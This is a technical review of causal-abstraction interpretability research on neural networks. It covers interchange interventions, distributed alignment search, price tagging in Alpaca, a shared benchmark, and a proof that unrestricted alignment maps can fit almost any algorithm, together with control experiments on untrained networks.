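The model with both equalities fitted the first hidden layer well, with an IIA between 0.88 and 1.00 that rose with the number of coordinates. IIA fell to between 0.51 and 0.67 at the second layer and to about 0.5 at the third, probably because the later layers have already merged the two equalities into the answer, so they can no longer be swapped separately. The first layer contains the concept, but few neurons represent it alone. The best block of neighbouring neurons there reached an IIA of only 0.60, and the assignment of single neurons closest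 to the learned rotation reached 0.73.

For comparison, a second high-level model had only one variable, the identity of the first item. This model also solves the task, by making all the comparisons in the last step, but its IIA never rose above 0.55 at any layer. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three training runs and were measured on the swaps that DAS trained on. But a rotation of 16 coordinates has few parameters compared with the 640,000 training examples, so memorisation is unlikely to explain a score near 1.00.

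The swaps in the table above don't show whether the copied part holds the equality or just the two items. To test this, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second one inside the subspace for "first pair equal", looking for a smaller part that behaves like the first item. The IIA for that part was 0.50 or 0.51, which is chance. Judging by this search, the network has discarded the item's identity and kept only the comparison.

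The same check had the opposite result in a language task. Each example was a pair of sentences that differed in one word, with one of the two words more general than the other. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "A man is talking to someone in a car", and a negation reverses the direction. The high-level model had one variable for whether the sentences contain a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. In a version of BERT that solves the task, DAS found a perfect match at layer 9, using 256 of the 768 coordinates for each variable. Assignments of single neurons scored about 0.5. (The paper also reports scores for a search over blocks of neurons, but they are identical to those for the equality task, which looks like a copying error.) Inside the subspace for "the first word entails the second", the researchers found a part that behaved like the identity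 of one of the words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. They concluded that the apparent representation of entailment was a pair of stored words, which some later step compares.

So IIA was 100% both in a network that had already computed the concept and in one that apparently held only the information needed to compute it. It took a second experiment to tell the two networks apart.

### Price tagging in Alpaca

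Those experiments used networks trained for a single task. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) instead studied Alpaca, a general instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. Its hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, too many to try every block size, so the researchers developed Boundless DAS, which learns the size as well. Each variable gets a stretch of the rotated coordinates with soft edges, where weights between 0 and 1 set how much of each coordinate comes from the source. The edges sharpen during training until every weight is 0 or 1. In the successful runs, Boundless DAS needed only 5 to 10% of the coordinates for each variable.

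The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca should answer "yes" if the amount is within the range and "no" otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models that solve the task perfectly and searched for the variables of each. Suppose the base has the range 2.00 to 6.00 and the amount 1.00. The correct answer is "no" because the amount is too low. The source has the range 3.00 to 8.00 and the amount 5.00. Copying "the amount is above the lower bound" from the source should change the answer to "yes".

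| High-level model | Variables to find in the network | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

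The baselines differ because swapping the middle of the range or the range itself changes the answer less often. The two boundary models therefore gained 0.36 to 0.40 over their baselines, and the others gained 0.10 to 0.12. The boundary scores exceed the 0.85 accuracy on the task because a swap can move Alpaca from a state in which it would answer wrongly into a better one.

Each figure is the highest across all the layers and words the researchers tried, using the best of three training runs at each, so selection raises the figures somewhat. For the model with both boundaries, they also replaced the learned rotation with a random one at a location that had scored well (layer 10, shortly after the amount), and the IIA fell from 0.83 to 0.53. The low scores of the other two models are harder to interpret because the search covered only the words from the amount onwards. The range comes earlier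 in the prompt, and Alpaca could have stored its midpoint there without the search finding it.

Wu and colleagues also tested the rotations in conditions not used in training. A rotation learned with the range 5.49 to 8.49 reached an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on the range 2.51 to 5.51. A rotation for both boundaries reached 0.83 when the prompt began with irrelevant text, and the same when the answers were "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No". On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the IIA was still 0.71, which suggests that the model uses the same variables on those prompts and makes its mistake at some other step.

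### A common benchmark

Over the next two years researchers proposed many ways of finding such features, and most tested their methods on their own data. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common test, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. In the part on causal variables, a participant submits a location in a network and a map that re-expresses the hidden state there. The benchmark swaps the chosen features and checks whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts.

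The benchmark standardises the models, tasks and source inputs, which had varied between earlier studies. It has four language models, from GPT-2 small with 117 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks include two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Every input comes with fixed source inputs, some of which change the correct answer and some of which don't. Mueller and colleagues stress that the source inputs largely define the task. If the source replaces Mary with a random name, for example, the network only has to rank the right name above a random one, which is a different task from producing the right name. A hidden test set, partly with new names and objects, guards against maps that only memorise the training pairs.

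DAS performed best at finding causal variables, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. DAS had an advantage because it trains on swaps that show what the variable should do, whereas an autoencoder learns its features without any information about which variable the researcher will look for. The result is therefore better evidence that this supervision helps than that autoencoder features are meaningless. Some of the test sets are also small. The multiple-choice task has 110 questions for training and 50 in the hidden test set, so differences of a few points there could be noise.

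A shared task later in 2025 invited teams to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reported significant gains in finding causal variables, from maps that first reduce the hidden state to a few dimensions and from non-linear maps. Only one team entered the causal-variable part of the task, with two methods. The gain from non-linear maps is hard to interpret, because a flexible enough map can produce a high IIA whatever the network computes. The benchmark takes the high-level model as given and ranks methods by how well they fit it, so it can show that one method finds a variable better than another, but not that the network has the variable.

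### When the accuracy is well below 100%

Most scores on large models are well above chance but well below 100%. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask how to interpret an IIA of 70%. The high-level model might be right for most inputs, or it might misdescribe the network and still often predict the correct answer.

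Researchers trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, *X*, *Y* and *Z*, each from 1 to 10, and ran DAS at every layer with high-level models for different stages of the sum. Up to layer 4, the hidden state held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it held only the total. In the layers between, none of the partial sums fitted well. The best was *X* + *Y*, perhaps because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to *X* but not *Z* when it processes *Y*. The researchers took the intermediate scores to mean that, at a given layer, the network has got further with the sum on some inputs than on others.

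Their remedy is a combined causal model, which uses different variables for different inputs. At some layer, for instance, one set of inputs might follow the model in which the network has already added *X* and *Y*, while another follows the model in which *Z* is still separate. To find the sets, the researchers run the swap on every pair of inputs, in both directions, for each high-level model. An algorithm then gives each model the largest set of inputs it can find on which the IIA stays above a chosen threshold. The remaining inputs go to a trivial model with a single variable for the total. The trivial model scores 100% at every layer because it specifies no intermediate steps, so the IIA alone doesn't measure how much a hypothesis explains. The researchers therefore also report the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, which they call the strength of the hypothesis.

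On a second task, evaluating logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", the single models explained at most half of the inputs with an IIA of 100%. One combination of models explained 75% and another 88%. At an IIA threshold of 80%, the combinations had no advantage because the single models already explained every input.

Part of the gain arises because the algorithm chooses the sets using the same swaps that it then scores, and never tests a swap between inputs from different sets. The logic task has only 64 inputs, and the sets are just lists of inputs, with no rule for where a new input belongs.

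Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, supply such a rule. Their method, published in May, has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that its ordinary mistakes don't count against the hypothesis.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, with DAS or by swapping a whole hidden vector.
3. Run all the swaps and look for a large set of inputs, a "bucket", in which at least 98% of pairs pass in both directions.
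4. Train a classifier to predict whether a new input belongs in the bucket, which tests whether the division holds for other inputs and shows what it depends on.

A small logic task shows how this can repair a hypothesis. GPT-2 small learned to report whether "(A and B) or D" is true, where A, B and D are simple facts about the input, each true half the time. Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude high-level model whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found a location for it with an IIA of about 0.78. The bucket there contained the inputs where "A and B" is false, so the answer depends only on D. This suggested that the location holds D rather than the answer.

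This reading fits the observed IIA of 0.78. If the location held only D, a swap would replace the base's D with the source's but leave the base's "A and B" in place, whereas the crude model predicts the source's answer. These outcomes differ when D is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the inputs. If the facts are independent, this happens 0.5 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19% of the time, which would give an IIA of about 0.81. A wrong hypothesis can therefore score fairly well because its predictions usually match those of the right one. The researchers then added "A and B" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which led them to A and B as separate variables and so to the formula the network uses. They could also rule out "(A or D) and (B or D)", which gives the same answer on every input.

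In a larger test, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model read ten short statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the relevant statement and then fetches the answer from there. Only 24% of pairs of inputs passed the swaps. The inputs that passed were mostly questions about the first three statements and the last, so the model seems to use position at the edges of the list and something else in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already found this pattern by plotting the scores for each position. Inputs selected by a classifier that used only position had an IIA of 90%, and those selected by one that used autoencoder features had an IIA of 98%.

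The last test examined how Llama 3.1 represents the language spoken in a city. A variant of DAS that tries to isolate this attribute from others, such as the country, reached an IIA of only 14.3%. Li and colleagues found buckets with an IIA of about 98%, one for English-speaking cities and one for Spanish-speaking ones. These scores mean little, because a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, and a subspace with no information about language would also pass. The 2021 study had guarded against this by requiring at least one swap that changes the predicted answer. Li and colleagues interpreted the result similarly, as a sign that the subspace separates a few large language groups without representing language in general.

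The method needs a task and a candidate hypothesis to start from, and the experiments mostly involve one variable at a time. With several interacting variables, small errors may add up until no large bucket remains.

### How much a high score proves

If the IIA is 100% over all pairs of inputs, the high-level model is an abstraction of the network for the values that the network produces. Wu and colleagues therefore say that such a score identifies a correct causal structure, though perhaps not the only one. If the pairs are a large random sample, the conclusion holds approximately, for inputs like those in the sample.

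Several high-level models can pass at once. In Alpaca, the model with one boundary and the model with two both scored well. They don't conflict, since the first just doesn't explain how Alpaca checks the upper bound. A low score doesn't prove that a concept is absent, because the network may encode it in a curved region that no rotation can isolate, or the researchers may not have thought of the right high-level model.

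Swaps may also create hidden states that no ordinary input produces, because they combine parts of the states from two real inputs. If a layer of the equality network kept the identity of the items alongside the comparison, a swap could leave it encoding two circles and the information that they differ. The network's answer would then show how its later layers use the comparison when it conflicts with the items' identities, which never happens on an ordinary input.

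The most serious doubt is that some of the agreement could come from the rotation and not from the network. For Alpaca, the rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries, and training adjusts them to make the score as high as possible. DAS can raise the IIA above chance even in networks with random weights, if they are large enough. The transfer tests are therefore better evidence about Alpaca than the score of 0.90, because a rotation that had only fitted the training swaps would be unlikely to work for a different price range or a different pair of answer words.

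## The proof that unrestricted maps fit almost any algorithm to almost any network

DAS searches only among rotations, but the definition of distributed abstraction allows any invertible alignment map. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that when all such maps are allowed, nearly every algorithm for a task counts as a description of any network that solves the task and meets a few weak conditions.

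### What the theorem claims

By Theorem 1 of their paper, if an algorithm A and a neural network N together satisfy five assumptions, then A is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of N. This means there is an alignment map for each layer, and a choice of coordinates for each of A's variables, such that N and A give the same output after every interchange intervention, including interventions on several variables at once and interventions that copy a value recorded during an earlier one. The IIA is therefore 100% over all interchange interventions, not just over a sample.

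When Sutter and colleagues write in their abstract that "any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm", they mean any algorithm for the task that the network solves. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, so the network and the algorithm already agree on every ordinary input. An algorithm for "and", for example, can't describe a network that computes "or".

The theorem also does not concern constructive abstraction, Beckers and Halpern's strict relation, which also covers values that no input produces. That relation requires the copied value to determine the high-level variable. In their 2026 paper on parasite features, Sutter and colleagues take this requirement to be met when different inputs give different hidden states. DAS experiments only swap values between runs, so the theorem applies to the relation that researchers test in practice. Beckers and Halpern's vote and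 weather models had already matched through a careless state map, but only because nobody intervened on them, while the match in the theorem holds under every swap.

### The five assumptions

- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends.
- **No lost information.** At every layer, different inputs give different hidden states.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, and for every possible output, some hidden state makes the rest of the network give that output, without a tie.
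- **Compatible order.** Each variable of the algorithm can have its own coordinate in the network, with variables that depend on others in later layers. At least one coordinate in each layer stays free.
- **Correct answers.** The network solves the task on every input.

The set of possible inputs is countable for text, because there are finitely many strings of each length, and for digital images, because each pixel takes one of finitely many values. It is uncountable for a network whose inputs can be any real numbers. Strictly speaking, this includes the network for the equality task, which receives vectors with entries between −0.5 and 0.5, although a computer can represent only finitely many such vectors.

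The compatible order assumption only requires that the network be deep and wide enough. The two equalities fit into a layer of 16 neurons. The assumption would exclude an algorithm whose longest chain of dependent steps exceeds the number of layers in the network, but researchers usually propose short algorithms.

The assumption that every output is reachable can fail in a language model. The model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, using a hidden state with far fewer numbers, and for geometric reasons some tokens may never get the highest score. Sutter and colleagues cite work by Grivas and colleagues, who found that such tokens are possible in theory but rare in practice. For most tasks, the assumption adds little to the assumption that the network answers correctly. If the network is always right and every output is the right answer to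 some input, then the hidden state for that input leads to that output. The reachability assumption is needed only for ties and for outputs that the algorithm gives only after a swap.

Few real networks are always right, and Alpaca made some errors on the price-tagging task. But if we leave out the inputs that a network gets wrong, the theorem applies to the rest.

### Different prompts give different hidden states

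The assumption that no information is lost looks the least plausible, because parts of a network do discard information. A common type of neuron outputs zero for every negative input, and layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size, gives the same result for two lists that differ only in scale. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out, language models are therefore not invertible as functions on arbitrary vectors. They can still be invertible on the hidden states that actual inputs produce, because those states are isolated points in a large space and two inputs would produce exactly the same state only by coincidence.

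Sutter and colleagues proved that such coincidences have probability zero in a transformer, the standard type of language model, before training, when its weights are random. Their proof considers the hidden states at all tokens of the input together. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a stronger result that also holds after training and applies to the hidden state at the last token alone. Sutter and colleagues had only conjectured the last-token case.

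Their argument treats the squared distance between the hidden states of two different prompts as a function of the weights. This function is analytic, meaning that near any point it equals a power series, because every component of the model is analytic. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, as a curve has no area. To rule out the first case, Nikolaou and colleagues describe one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. If the prompts differ at an early word, for instance, an attention head can copy that word's identity to the last position. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of giving the two prompts the same hidden state. There are finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the probability that any two of them share a hidden state is also zero.

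Training could in principle move the weights into the set where collisions happen. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent stretches and bends the space of weights but, except on a set with zero volume, does not flatten it. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof does not cover weights set by hand, such as identical embeddings for two words, or rounding, or activation functions with a kink, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared 100,000 prompts in about 5 billion pairs and found none at any layer of any model they tried. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters was 0.001 apart, a thousand times their threshold for a collision. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either. They also wrote an algorithm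 that recovers a prompt from its hidden states by trying candidate tokens one position at a time. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small without error.

The network for the equality task is not a transformer, so neither proof applies to it. Sutter and colleagues ran 1,280,000 random inputs through it, repeated this ten times, and never saw two identical hidden states. The closest pairs of inputs were about 0.085 apart, but the closest pairs of hidden states in the third layer were only about 0.0003 apart. In that layer, hidden states from inputs with different values of the two equalities stayed at least about 0.015 apart. The network keeps the identity of the items in principle, but in differences so small that they would be hard for a map to use.

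### The proof

Sutter and colleagues build the alignment map layer by layer. If a layer holds no variable of the algorithm, the map leaves its hidden states unchanged. At a layer that holds a variable, they build the map in two steps, which could be called naming and filling.

Naming deals with the hidden states that occur when nobody intervenes at this layer. There are countably many of them, since there are countably many inputs and countably many earlier swaps. The real numbers are uncountable, so each of these hidden states can have its own real number as a name. The map sends each one to a list with its name in every coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the hidden state. The proof allows different names in different coordinates, but one name is enough. Because no layer loses information, the hidden state identifies the input and any earlier swaps, and from these one can compute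 the value of every variable in the algorithm.

The filling step handles swaps at this layer. A swap writes the source's name into the variable's coordinate and leaves the base's name in the others, so the list contains two different names. No ordinary run produces such a list, and the map does not yet connect it to a hidden state, so Sutter and colleagues can choose one. The two names identify the source and the base, which determine the algorithm's answer after the swap. By the assumption about reachable outputs, some hidden state leads to that answer. Since the network's output changes continuously and the answer ranks first without a tie, every hidden state in a small ball around this one leads to it too. The ball contains uncountably many hidden states and only countably many are already in use, so each mixed list can have an unused one of its own. After the swap, the network then gives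 exactly the answer that the algorithm predicts.

The final step extends the map to the remaining hidden states so that it is invertible everywhere. The map does not have to be continuous.

When several variables share a layer, a researcher may overwrite all of the variables' coordinates with names from different sources. The layer's free coordinate matters in this case because it still holds the name of the base.

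The proof works only for countably many interventions. There are countably many swaps, but setting a coordinate to any real number would allow uncountably many interventions, so the proof as it stands does not extend to the strict relation. The proof also relies on exact real numbers. On a computer, a 32-bit coordinate has about 4.3 billion possible values, so it can distinguish at most that many inputs.

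When the algorithm has variables at several layers, the proof also requires that the later layers not merge any of the hidden states, whether they come from real inputs or were added by filling. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues does not guarantee this for the added states, because no prompt produces them. The proof leaves freedom in choosing these states, so it can probably avoid any that a later layer would merge. This would fail only if the later layers sent every patch of suitable states to a single point. The problem does not arise if all the variables are at one layer, as in the model with both equalities.

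### A network that computes XOR

A case with four inputs shows the whole construction. The input consists of two bits, *p* and *q*, and the task is XOR: the answer is "true" if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons,

*h*₁ = max(0, *p* − *q*), *h*₂ = max(0, *q* − *p*) and *h*₃ = *p*,

and outputs "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 0.5. The inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 give the hidden states (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the network is always right. At this layer it has already computed the answer. It also keeps a copy of the first bit in *h*₃, but nothing later in the network uses it.

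Three algorithms each have one variable. The first-bit algorithm's variable is *p*, which it compares with the second input bit to produce the output. The second-bit algorithm's variable is *q*, which it compares with the first input bit. The XOR algorithm's variable is the answer itself. Only the XOR algorithm describes what the network does from this layer on.

Linear maps distinguish the three correctly. The XOR algorithm passes with the direction *h*₁ + *h*₂, since swapping along it gives the base the source's answer. For the first-bit algorithm, no linear map works, however many coordinates one swaps. With a linear map, a swap always changes *h*₁ + *h*₂ by *t*(source) − *t*(base), where *t* is some weighted sum of the three activations. Three swaps then lead to a contradiction:

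- With base 00 and source 10, the answer should become "true". The sum starts at 0 and has to exceed 0.5, so *t*(10) > *t*(00) + 0.5.
- With base 01 and source 00, the answer should stay "true". The sum starts at 1 and has to stay above 0.5, so *t*(00) > *t*(01) − 0.5. Together with the previous line, this gives *t*(10) > *t*(01).
- With base 01 and source 10, the answer should become "false". The sum has to fall from 1 to 0.5 or less, so *t*(10) ≤ *t*(01) − 0.5, which is impossible.

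The same reasoning excludes the second-bit algorithm.

An unrestricted map fits all three algorithms. We can name each hidden state after the input that produces it. The map sends the hidden state for 10 to the pair (10, 10), where the first entry is the coordinate for the variable and the second stands for the other two coordinates. A swap from source 10 into base 01 gives the pair (10, 01). Of the 16 possible pairs, four have two matching entries. For these, the inverse map must return the network's own hidden state for that input, so the network gives its usual answer. For the other 12, we can choose which hidden state the inverse map returns. The table shows the answer each algorithm requires when the base is 01.

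| Source | First-bit algorithm | Second-bit algorithm | XOR algorithm | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | true | false | false | free |
| 01 | true | true | true | tied to the network's behaviour |
| 10 | false | false | true | free |
| 11 | false | true | false | free |

The algorithms must agree on any tied pair, because a swap between identical inputs changes nothing and all three solve the task. On the free pairs, the inverse map can be chosen to satisfy any of the algorithms. With the 12 free pairs numbered from 1 to 12, the map sends pair *k* to the hidden state (1, 0, 10 + *k*) if the algorithm requires "true" and to (0, 0, 10 + *k*) if it requires "false". These 12 states differ from each other and from the four that real inputs produce, and the network gives the required answer on each. Each algorithm therefore reaches an IIA of 100% at the same place in the same network. The three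 maps differ only in where they send some of the free pairs.

Requiring the map to be smooth would not exclude one like this, however contrived it may look. In two or more dimensions, for any two finite lists of distinct points of the same length, a smooth invertible map takes one list to the other.

The example meets all five assumptions. It has four inputs, their hidden states are distinct, both answers are reachable, one variable leaves two coordinates free, and the network computes XOR correctly. The neuron *h*₃ has no effect on the network's output, but without it no map could fit the first-bit algorithm. The inputs 00 and 11 would both give the hidden state (0, 0), violating the assumption that hidden states are distinct. As sources, they would then supply identical values, but on the base 01, the source 00 should leave the answer at "true" and the source 11 should change it to "false".

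With *n* inputs there are *n*² pairs, and only *n* of them are tied to the network's behaviour. In the BERT experiment with 1,000 sentence pairs, that would be 1,000 out of a million swaps. The share is smaller with more variables. In the equality task with three shapes, only 81 of the 531,441 ways to choose a base and two sources are tied. The assumption about correct answers matters only for the tied swaps. A network that got all 1,000 inputs wrong could still reach an IIA of 99.9% over all pairs, provided that its hidden states identify the inputs and can lead to every output. Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect scores in language models that cannot do the task.

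### What an existence proof leaves open

In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm's computation. Building the map requires running the algorithm on each pair of inputs to find the required output, then picking a hidden state that leads to it. The network only has to distinguish its inputs and be able to produce each output. The map is the causal counterpart of a probe that computes the concept itself. Since every network that satisfies the assumptions passes for every algorithm, passing is no evidence that a network uses one algorithm rather than another. Philosophers have long discussed a similar worry, that under a loose enough definition of computation, any physical object computes anything.

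Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists. They don't guarantee that training would find it, that it could be learned from limited data, or that it would work on new inputs. Their construction requires complete knowledge of the hidden states and of how the network responds to them, and they describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. In the XOR example, a map built from three of the inputs settles 9 pairs. The fourth input adds 7 more, and the first 9 don't help fill them in. The table of pairs also grows with the square of the number of inputs, so a map of limited size eventually can't hold it. In one of their experiments, a map that fitted 1,000 training swaps almost perfectly did little better than chance when there were 1,280,000.

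Testing a map on new inputs excludes maps that merely store answers, but not maps that follow a rule. For example, a map could read the two items from the hidden state, compare them, and move the state to a place that leads to the right output. That map would work on items it had never seen, even though the network itself never compares them at that point. Sutter and colleagues report that some of their learned maps did work on unseen data, and they leave open what makes this possible.

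The theorem does not apply to DAS with rotations, and linear maps gave the right verdict in the XOR example. But verdicts from such restricted maps depend on the assumption that networks encode concepts linearly, which is not part of the definition of causal abstraction. Linear maps can miss non-linear concepts, while more flexible maps can find concepts that the network does not use. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity in a map is justified by a given gain in accuracy.

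## Control experiments on untrained and incapable networks

Sutter and colleagues trained maps on networks that could not be using the proposed algorithm, to see whether gradient descent would find the maps that the theorem guarantees. A test for a concept should fail on such networks. If it succeeds on them too, its success on a trained network is weak evidence that the network contains the concept.

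An untrained network still has its random starting weights, so it is very unlikely to compute "first pair equal". An incapable network has been trained but still fails the task. The untrained network is the cleaner control because an incapable one may represent the concept correctly and go wrong at a later step, as Alpaca seems to have done on some price-tagging prompts. However, a random layer usually passes on a scrambled copy of its input, so a search for the identity of the first item might correctly find it even in an untrained network. The control therefore works best for concepts that a network has to compute rather than carry over from its input.

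Wu and colleagues tried a random rotation on the trained Alpaca network. This control only shows the score without any search. Running the whole search on an untrained network shows how high a score the search can reach when the network has learned nothing.

### Three kinds of map on the equality task

Sutter and colleagues began with the equality task and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each of the four items was a list of four numbers. After training on about a million examples, the network was more than 99% accurate. They tried three high-level models that solve the task. One has both equalities as variables, another has only "first pair equal", and the last has only the identity of the first item. For each model, they trained maps on 1,280,000 swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones. Chance IIA is about 50%.

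They compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the hidden state as it is, and a search assigns neurons to each variable, adding one at a time. The second kind is a rotation, as in DAS. (They call these maps linear, but they allow only orthogonal matrices.) The third kind, a reversible network, can also bend the space. Each of its layers splits the hidden state into two halves, **a** and **b**, and computes

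**a**′ = **a** + *F*(**b**) and **b**′ = **b** + *G*(**a**′),

where *F* and *G* are small neural networks. Subtracting in the opposite order recovers the original halves:

**b** = **b**′ − *G*(**a**′) and **a** = **a**′ − *F*(**b**).

The layer is therefore invertible whatever *F* and *G* compute, even if they compute something complicated, such as whether two items match. Adding layers or enlarging *F* and *G* makes the map more flexible.

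The identity map generally had the lowest IIA. With rotations, the two models that use equalities had a much lower IIA at the third layer than at earlier layers. This resembled the decline that Geiger and colleagues had found, and it suggested that the network merges the equalities in its deeper layers. But when the map was a ten-layer reversible network, both models fitted almost perfectly at every layer. Either the third layer still holds the equalities in a form that no rotation can isolate, or the map recomputes them from the information that is left. The scores don't distinguish between these possibilities, so they no longer show where the network represents the concept.

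In the untrained network, the model with both equalities reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% at the first layer with the most complex map. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training. In untrained networks, the later layers were easier to align than the first.

The model with only the first item was an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their reversible network, which could fit a small set of swaps for this model but not the full set. If they are right, the failure doesn't show that the test can reject an algorithm the network probably doesn't use, because a larger map might succeed. In the first half of a short training run, the maps did align this model to some extent, mainly at the third layer, but later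 they no longer could.

A further task has six items in three pairs, and the answer is "true" if the first two pairs both match or the last two pairs both match. One high-level model has a variable for each half of the "or". Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the outer pairs does, and requires both. The two models give the same answer for every input. With rotations, the second model fitted better, especially in later layers, where the IIA of the first approached 50%. Sutter and colleagues report that these findings corroborate those on the equality task.

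### Naming the recipient in Pythia models

The experiments on language models used the Pythia family, which comes with saved copies from many stages of training. The task was to name the recipient in a short passage about two people. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana".

The high-level model has one variable, which is true if the giver is the person named first. The answer is the second name if the variable is true, and the first if it is false. Suppose the base is the sentence about Juana and Kristi, and the source is about two other people, with the giver named first. The variable is false in the base and true in the source, so after the swap the model should answer "Kristi", whatever the names in the source. Sutter and colleagues swapped half of the coordinates at the middle layer, trained each map on a million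 swaps, and scored the answer as a choice between the two names.

The models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, and those with 31 million and 70 million did not, yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. The IIA was perfect for all four models before training, but lower for the two small ones after training. If the IIA measured whether a model uses the algorithm, training would have partly removed an algorithm that the random weights already had. Sutter and colleagues suggest instead that the hidden states of small models may bunch together along a few directions late in training, which would make it harder for the map to extract the necessary information.

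They also followed the 410-million-parameter model through training, where it began to solve the task only around step 3,000. When the map was a reversible network with eight layers, IIA was nearly perfect at every step they tested, including before training. A four-layer map did almost as well but dipped at step 1,000, perhaps because the model was then mostly predicting common words regardless of context, so its hidden states had little influence on its output. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect IIA only later in training. Rotations came close to a perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy.

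Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five copies of the model, each trained from a different random starting point. One copy never learned the task. Another learned it, but even complex maps could not align the algorithm with it. The researchers suspect they had not trained the map well enough. When they trained a map on the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat from about step 4,000 to step 6,000 and then suddenly fell. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that no alignment existed. A low IIA with a non-linear map is therefore weak evidence that an alignment is absent.

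### A test with new names

In these experiments, the training swaps and test swaps used different sentences but the same names. For the 410-million-parameter model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test with separate sets of names for training and testing.

| Model and map | Same names in training and test | New names in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, rotation | low | low |
| Untrained, reversible network | perfect | low |
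| Trained, rotation | nearly perfect | fairly high |
| Trained, reversible network | perfect | perfect |

In their discussion, Sutter and colleagues describe this simply as a failure of the learned map to generalise, but the map failed only in the untrained model. The non-linear map still worked perfectly for the trained model.

A likely reason is that in an untrained model the map must learn separately for each name which hidden states make the model output that name. What it has learned about "Juana" doesn't help with a name it has never seen. A trained model already has a general way to output a name from earlier in the sentence, so the map only needs to change which of the two names the model picks.

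The test with new names therefore distinguished the trained model from the untrained one, which the ordinary test with non-linear maps could not do. The experiment covered only one model and one task. The result doesn't show that the trained model uses this particular algorithm, since the same map might fit other algorithms that solve the task.

### How a map can fit a network that fails the task

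The untrained equality network shows how such a fit can arise. Sutter and colleagues define its first-layer hidden state as the input multiplied by a 16-by-16 weight matrix. When its weights are random, such a matrix is invertible with probability 1, so the hidden state contains all four items in scrambled form. A flexible map can unscramble them, compare the first two, and store the result in the coordinates that the swap replaces.

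After the swap, the inverse of the map has to turn the new coordinates into a hidden state for which the remaining layers output the right answer. These layers have random weights, but they usually output "true" for some hidden states and "false" for others, and gradient descent can adjust the map to produce either kind. As in the proof, the map does the computation, so the network's own mistakes hardly affect the score.

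### Why rotations seem to give the right verdict

In the Pythia experiment, rotations gave low IIA for a model that couldn't do the task and high IIA for one that could, as a good test should. Sutter and colleagues write that they are tempted to conclude that these models encode the relevant concept linearly and that researchers should use only rotations, but they cannot make this intuition formal enough to justify it.

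The argument assumes what it is meant to support, because the model may already contain the variable before step 3,000 in a form that rotations can't isolate. The model's accuracy doesn't settle whether it does. On the equality task, the network was almost always right, yet rotations scored poorly at its third layer. If that layer encodes the equalities non-linearly, the rotations failed to detect variables that were there.

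Another difficulty is that a competent model need not use the proposed algorithm. We would expect scores to rise with competence if models used the algorithm, but they might also rise because it is easier to steer the output of a model that can already name either person.

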